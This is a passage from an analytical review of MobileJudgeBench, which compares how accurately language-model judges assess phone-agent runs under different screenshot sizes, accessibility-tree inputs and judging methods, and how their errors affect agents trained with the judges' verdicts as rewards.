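Wang, Gu and colleagues adapted five judging methods from earlier benchmarks, added a simple one of their own, and ran each with five models. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

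| Method | What the judge receives | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GLM-4.6V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple baseline | Actions and up to 48 small screenshots | 90.8 | 90.9 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 84.9 |
| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with the agent's taps marked | 90.6 | 89.8 | 84.7 | 80.1 | 82.2 |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, its elements and a summary of the steps | 82.8 | 89.3 | 87.2 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
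| AndroidArena | Actions and tree text for the whole run | 88.2 | 87.7 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 83.9 |
| A3, essential states | Screenshots, checked against a list of sub-goals | 78.1 | 83.7 | 81.3 | 80.0 | 81.9 |
| A3, final state | Last screenshot and its tree | 76.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.1 |

Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The simple baseline was the best method with three of the models and came within 1.2 points of the best with the other two. Switching models could change the same method's accuracy by 6 to 10 points.

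### Fewer, larger screenshots

The main test of image size used the simple baseline with three settings that allow roughly the same total number of pixels:

| Screenshots allowed | Share of the original pixels | Maximum total, in full-size screenshots | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1/4 | 4 | 91.2% | 86.5% |
| 48 | 1/16 | 3 | 90.6% | 85.6% |
| 192 | 1/64 | 3 | 86.6% | 82.3% |

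GPT-5-mini gave only about six more correct verdicts with the 16 larger screenshots than with the 48 smaller ones, and Qwen about eight more, which could easily be chance. The drop to the smallest size had a more convincing effect, with about 37 fewer correct verdicts from GPT-5-mini and 31 fewer from Qwen.

Almost all of that drop must come from the lower resolution. Only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48 screenshots, so for the other 919 the judge received the same screenshots under both settings, and only the resolution differed.

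For the same reason, the three settings use different numbers of pixels on most runs. At the largest size, 12 screenshots have as many pixels as 3 full-size screenshots, compared with 0.75 at the middle size and 0.19 at the smallest. On a short run, the 16-screenshot setting uses four times as many pixels as the 48-screenshot setting and is at best slightly more accurate.

Wang, Gu and colleagues call the number of screenshots the dominant design choice. That seems right when there are very few screenshots. GPT-5-mini judged 87.1% of the runs correctly with three full-size screenshots and 89.6% with up to eight at a sixteenth of the size. Raising the limit from eight to 48 at that smaller size added only about one more percentage point.

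MobileJudgeBench also tested choosing the eight screenshots by what the agent was doing, giving priority to moments such as typing or switching apps, to try to catch confirmations that appear only briefly. This method scored 89.3%, compared with 89.6% for evenly spaced screenshots. The agent's action may not indicate that the next screen matters, as with brief error dialogs on the web.

### How small the letters become

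Emulated phones in this field typically have a screen 1,080 pixels wide and 2,400 high. *MAS-Bench* (2025), another phone benchmark, uses this size, and *Mirage-1* (2025), which describes a phone agent, reports it for AndroidWorld, the test platform whose code MobileJudgeBench builds on. Keeping a quarter of the pixels halves both the width and the height, so letters also become half as high:

| Share of the original pixels | Screen height | Letters originally 32 pixels high | Letters originally 20 pixels high |
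| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 2,400 | 32 | 20 |
| 1/4 | 1,200 | 16 | 10 |
| 1/16 | 600 | 8 | 5 |
| 1/64 | 300 | 4 | 2.5 |

*MAS-Bench* gives a density of 420 dots per inch, at which a 32-pixel letter is about 2 mm high. Captions and small grey labels are often smaller.

Some characters can't be drawn properly at a height of four pixels. An "8" needs at least five rows, three for its horizontal strokes and two for the gaps between them. At four pixels, "250 g" and "280 g" may differ only in a few shades of grey. Eight pixels leave room for the strokes, which fits the finding that accuracy did not drop until text shrank from eight pixels to four.

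Besides the screenshots, GPT-5-mini had the list of actions, including any words the agent typed, and it could recognise many screens from their layout. So its 86.6% accuracy with such tiny text doesn't mean that it could read the text.

The average also includes many tasks that don't depend on small text. When the outcome does depend on it, such as the weight in grey type in the coffee run, the smallest setting could lower accuracy by far more than four points. Wang, Gu and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for such tasks.

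### What happens to a 4K desktop screenshot

Desktop screens can be much larger than phone screens. Sun and colleagues collected some of their Windows runs at 4K resolution (3840 × 2160 pixels). At that resolution, the judge model's own limits on image size matter even if all screenshots are sent at full size.

The table shows what happens to a 4K screenshot under the current limits of Anthropic and OpenAI. The OpenAI rows are calculated from OpenAI's published rules. The letters in the screenshot are 24 pixels high, about the height of 12-pixel letters on a 4K display set to 200% scaling.

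| Model and setting | Size after resizing | 24-pixel letters become | Image tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" (the default) | 3840 × 2160 | 24 pixels | 9,792 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576 × 1449 | 16 pixels | 4,784 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | about 2104 × 1184 | 13 pixels | about 2,930 |
| Older Claude models | 1456 × 819 | 9 pixels | 1,560 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512 × 288 | 3 pixels | 173 |

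If the display shows everything at normal size, the letters start at 12 pixels and every height in the table is halved. An older Claude model would then receive letters between four and five pixels high, close to the size at which the phone judges lost accuracy. This comparison is only rough, because the models differ and so do phone and desktop tasks.

Google's *Media resolution* gives token limits for Gemini 3 and 4 but no pixel sizes. An image gets up to 1,120 tokens by default and 2,240 at the highest setting, which Google recommends for uses such as operating computers. If a 4K screenshot used the full limit, each token would cover about 86 × 86 pixels by default and 61 × 61 at the highest setting. At GPT-6 Astra's default setting, each token covers 32 × 32 pixels. Tokens from different companies may hold different amounts of detail, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

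Keeping the detail in screenshots can be expensive. Anthropic estimates that a thousand 4K images cost about $19 with Claude Opus 5.5, so a run with 50 of them would cost about $0.96 to judge once. The API also returns an error if a request contains more than 20 images and any of them is over 3,000 pixels on a side, so someone with 50 4K screenshots has to shrink them first or split the run.

Both companies advise making sure that small text is large enough to read. One option is to send the judge the whole screen at a modest size and a full-size crop of the relevant part, but it is hard to know which part is relevant before the run has been judged.

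### Adding accessibility trees

An accessibility tree avoids the problem of small type because its text is equally clear at any screen size. Wang, Gu and colleagues gave the simple baseline three full-size screenshots (the first, the last and one from the middle) and then added text. In every version, the judge also had the list of actions.

| Added to the actions and three screenshots | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-5-mini |
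| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| Accessibility trees | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Agent's reasoning | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| Both | 84.1% | 89.9% |

Adding accessibility trees alone gave Qwen about three more correct verdicts out of 931 and GPT-5-mini about four fewer. This is effectively no change, much like the result of the web test with GPT-4o mini. When GPT-5-mini also had the agent's reasoning, the trees added about ten correct verdicts, but it isn't clear whether that is a real effect or chance.

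GPT-5-mini probably processed somewhat smaller versions of the "full-size" screenshots. Under the limits in the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Images and vision*, a 1080 × 2400 screenshot shrinks to about 832 × 1848 for this model. Letters 32 pixels high would still be about 25 pixels high after shrinking, so illegible text is unlikely to have been a problem in this test.

More screenshots helped GPT-5-mini more than accessibility trees did, even when the screenshots were a sixteenth of the size. A tree has less to add about a screen when the judge already has a readable screenshot of it. But I would have expected the trees to help with the missing screens, because three screenshots leave out most of a typical run and the prompt has a place for visible elements under every step.

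One possible explanation is that the list of actions already contained most of what the judge needed from those steps. Another is that the decisive entry was hard to find in a long list of elements. The test can't distinguish between them.

The AndroidArena method works mainly from tree text and uses screenshots only when a run has no text record. It was less accurate than the simple baseline with all five models, by 1 to 7 points. The errors, calculated from the published precision and recall, went mostly in one direction:

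| Judge | Successes rejected (of 492) | Failures accepted (of 439) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini, tree text | 56 | 54 |
| GPT-5-mini, screenshots | 24 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, tree text | 163 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, screenshots | 69 | 61 |

With accessibility-tree text, both models accepted fewer failed runs but rejected more than twice as many successful ones. In some runs, the only visible sign of success may be a changed colour or icon, which the tree can omit. The two methods also use different instructions, so the type of input may not fully explain the difference.

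Accessibility-tree text from the whole run was still more useful than the screenshot and tree of the last screen combined. AndroidArena's method, which uses the text from the whole run, beat A3's final-state method with every model.

### Why the agent's reasoning added so little

Including the agent's reasoning did not improve Qwen's score and raised GPT-5-mini's by 1.7 points. The GPT-5-mini result is close to OSReward's, where removing only the reasoning lowered the score by 1.8 points. The agent's text mattered far more than the choice of screenshots in OSReward, but the 7.2-point drop there came from removing the agent's reasoning and actions together.

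MobileJudgeBench does not test judges without the actions, so the nearest comparison is between two of its adapted methods. AgentRewardBench's method and A3's final-state method both use the last screenshot and its elements, but only AgentRewardBench's also uses a summary of the steps. AgentRewardBench's method was 3 to 9 points more accurate, or 6.4 on average. This difference is similar to the loss in OSReward, but the two methods also have different instructions, so the summary may not account for all of it.

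Shorter runs may also make the text less important. According to Sun and colleagues, phone runs take around a dozen steps, while desktop runs can take a hundred. Three screenshots spread over a 12-step run show roughly what happened, which leaves fewer gaps for the text to fill.

Another difference is that more screenshots helped on MobileJudgeBench, while going from one to sixteen had no consistent effect on OSReward. Where in the run the screenshots came from could explain this. OSReward took its additional screenshots from the end of the run, where they often show much the same thing, and its judges already had the agent's full account. MobileJudgeBench took them from the whole run, and its judge had no such account.

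Wang, Gu and colleagues conclude that a judge with enough screenshots doesn't need accessibility trees or reasoning. That may well be true for short phone runs, but in their published comparison they added these only when the judge had three screenshots.

### Errors that most methods share

To find errors that don't depend on one particular method, Wang, Gu and colleagues looked for runs that at least four of the five adapted methods got wrong. There were 48 with GPT-5-mini and 78 with Qwen. They sorted these by cause:

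| Cause | Wrong verdict | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relied too much on the last screen | Rejected | 12 | 1 |
| Didn't recognise what counted as success | Rejected | 9 | 4 |
| Change not visible in the screenshots | Rejected | 7 | 1 |
| No visible confirmation of an action such as deleting | Rejected | 2 | 1 |
| Screen looked right | Accepted | 8 | 17 |
| Only part of the task done | Accepted | 5 | 27 |
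| Condition ignored, such as "nearest" | Accepted | 5 | 27 |

In one case, a user wanted the cheapest one-way flight from Hong Kong to London on 31 August. The agent reached a results page with the right route and date but never named the cheapest flight. The judges accepted the run because the screen looked right. They may have read everything on it correctly, but they treated the results page as the answer.

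In another, the agent had to create a folder called "Agent_created". It did so and then moved to a different part of the phone's storage. The last screenshot didn't show the folder, so the judges rejected the run.

Two of the five methods give the model only the last screenshot, which partly explains why it relies on that screen. But a run is on the list only if at least two of the other three methods were also wrong about it, so some judges made this error even though they had evidence from earlier screens.

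Sometimes no screenshot contains the evidence. One agent successfully added several songs to a playing queue through a menu, but the judges rejected the run because the agent never opened the queue. The list of actions could have helped them, but larger screenshots wouldn't have. A stricter judge would doubt the run's success because no screenshot shows the queue, and the simple baseline is instructed not to assume anything beyond the evidence.

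Some causes can overlap with misreading. For example, a judge that accepts the wrong car park as the nearest may have ignored the distances or misread one of them. The categories are clear, since two people who independently sorted 30 of the cases agreed on 29. But the categories describe what the judge got wrong about the task, not how it processed the screen.

The selection probably also leaves out many misreads, because the five methods give the model different screenshots, and AndroidArena gives it mostly text. A misread of small type in one screenshot is less likely to affect four of the methods than the model's tendency to ignore a condition.

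### False rejections and false successes

In the shared errors with GPT-5-mini, the judge rejected 30 successes and accepted 18 failures. With Qwen, it rejected 7 successes and accepted 71 failures. Wang, Gu and colleagues describe GPT-5-mini as conservative and Qwen as permissive.

The full results make this look less like a fixed trait of GPT-5-mini. The table lists rejected successes, then accepted failures, with both counts again calculated from the published precision and recall.

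| Method | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A3, final state | 187 / 32 | 84 / 88 |
| A3, essential states | 178 / 26 | 88 / 98 |
| AgentRewardBench | 122 / 38 | 23 / 118 |
| AndroidArena | 56 / 54 | 43 / 100 |
| SPA-Bench | 22 / 65 | 9 / 176 |
| Simple baseline | 24 / 62 | 37 / 96 |

GPT-5-mini was very strict with both A3 methods and the AgentRewardBench method. With the two methods that use screenshots from the whole run and require one overall verdict, it wrongly accepted more than twice as many runs as it wrongly rejected. It seems to reject a run when it has too little evidence or has to confirm a list of sub-goals. With every method, Qwen wrongly accepted more runs than it wrongly rejected, though the difference was very small with the A3 methods.

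With the SPA-Bench method, Qwen's estimates of the agents' success rates were off by 17 points on average, mostly because it accepted many failures as successes. It still put the agents in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would be perfect). Across all 30 combinations of method and model, F1 predicted well how accurately a judge ranked agents, but precision did not. Precision may matter more when judges are used for training.

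### Judges as training rewards

Wang, Gu and colleagues then used judges to train an agent, UI-TARS-7B, on the easy tasks in AndroidWorld. The agent made eight attempts at a task, each attempt received a reward of 1 or 0, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The reward came either from AndroidWorld's checking rules or from the simple baseline with one of three models. Whichever source supplied the reward, they measured the agent's success with AndroidWorld's rules.

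| Source of the reward | Accuracy on AndroidWorld runs | Best success, easy tasks | Best success, all 116 tasks | Success at the end of training, all tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

The best results rank in the same order as the judges' accuracy. The rules have an unfair advantage, though, because they set both the reward and the final score. An agent that learned to satisfy a mistaken rule would get credit for it, so Wang, Gu and colleagues treat the rules' result as an upper limit.

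GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2's errors were mostly rejections of successful runs, while Qwen's were mostly acceptances of failed ones. GPT-5.2 had a precision of 93.7% and Qwen 80.2%. The published figures imply that GPT-5.2 accepted about 4 of the 127 failed AndroidWorld runs and rejected 19 of the 78 successful ones, while Qwen accepted about 18 and rejected 5.

A false success can be especially harmful in this kind of training. If all eight attempts fail but the judge accepts one, training reinforces only that attempt. At these rates, if errors were independent, Qwen would accept at least one attempt in about 70% of groups where all eight fail, and GPT-5.2 would in about 23%. In practice, a judge may repeat the same error across attempts. If it accepts all eight failures, they all score the same and the agent learns nothing from the group.

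The agent trained with GPT-5.2 reached a higher best score on the easy tasks, by 2.7 points. This gap is what one would expect if false successes do more harm, but it is only about 5 more successes in 183 attempts. It also depends on comparing the best saved version of each agent. At the end of training, the two agents were tied on the full set of tasks. Wang, Gu and colleagues call the comparison suggestive, not conclusive.

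Even that may be slightly generous, because the reported computing time implies one training run for each source of reward, and the three repetitions varied only the test tasks. A second training run with the same judge could have ended a few points higher or lower.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of misreading. The judges' wrong rewards could come from small text, an ignored condition, a change that no screenshot showed or a disagreement with the rules. All three judges received screenshots 600 pixels high, so the experiment didn't test the effect of resolution either. A cleaner experiment would train two agents with the same judge and the same screenshots, 600 pixels high for one agent and 300 for the other.
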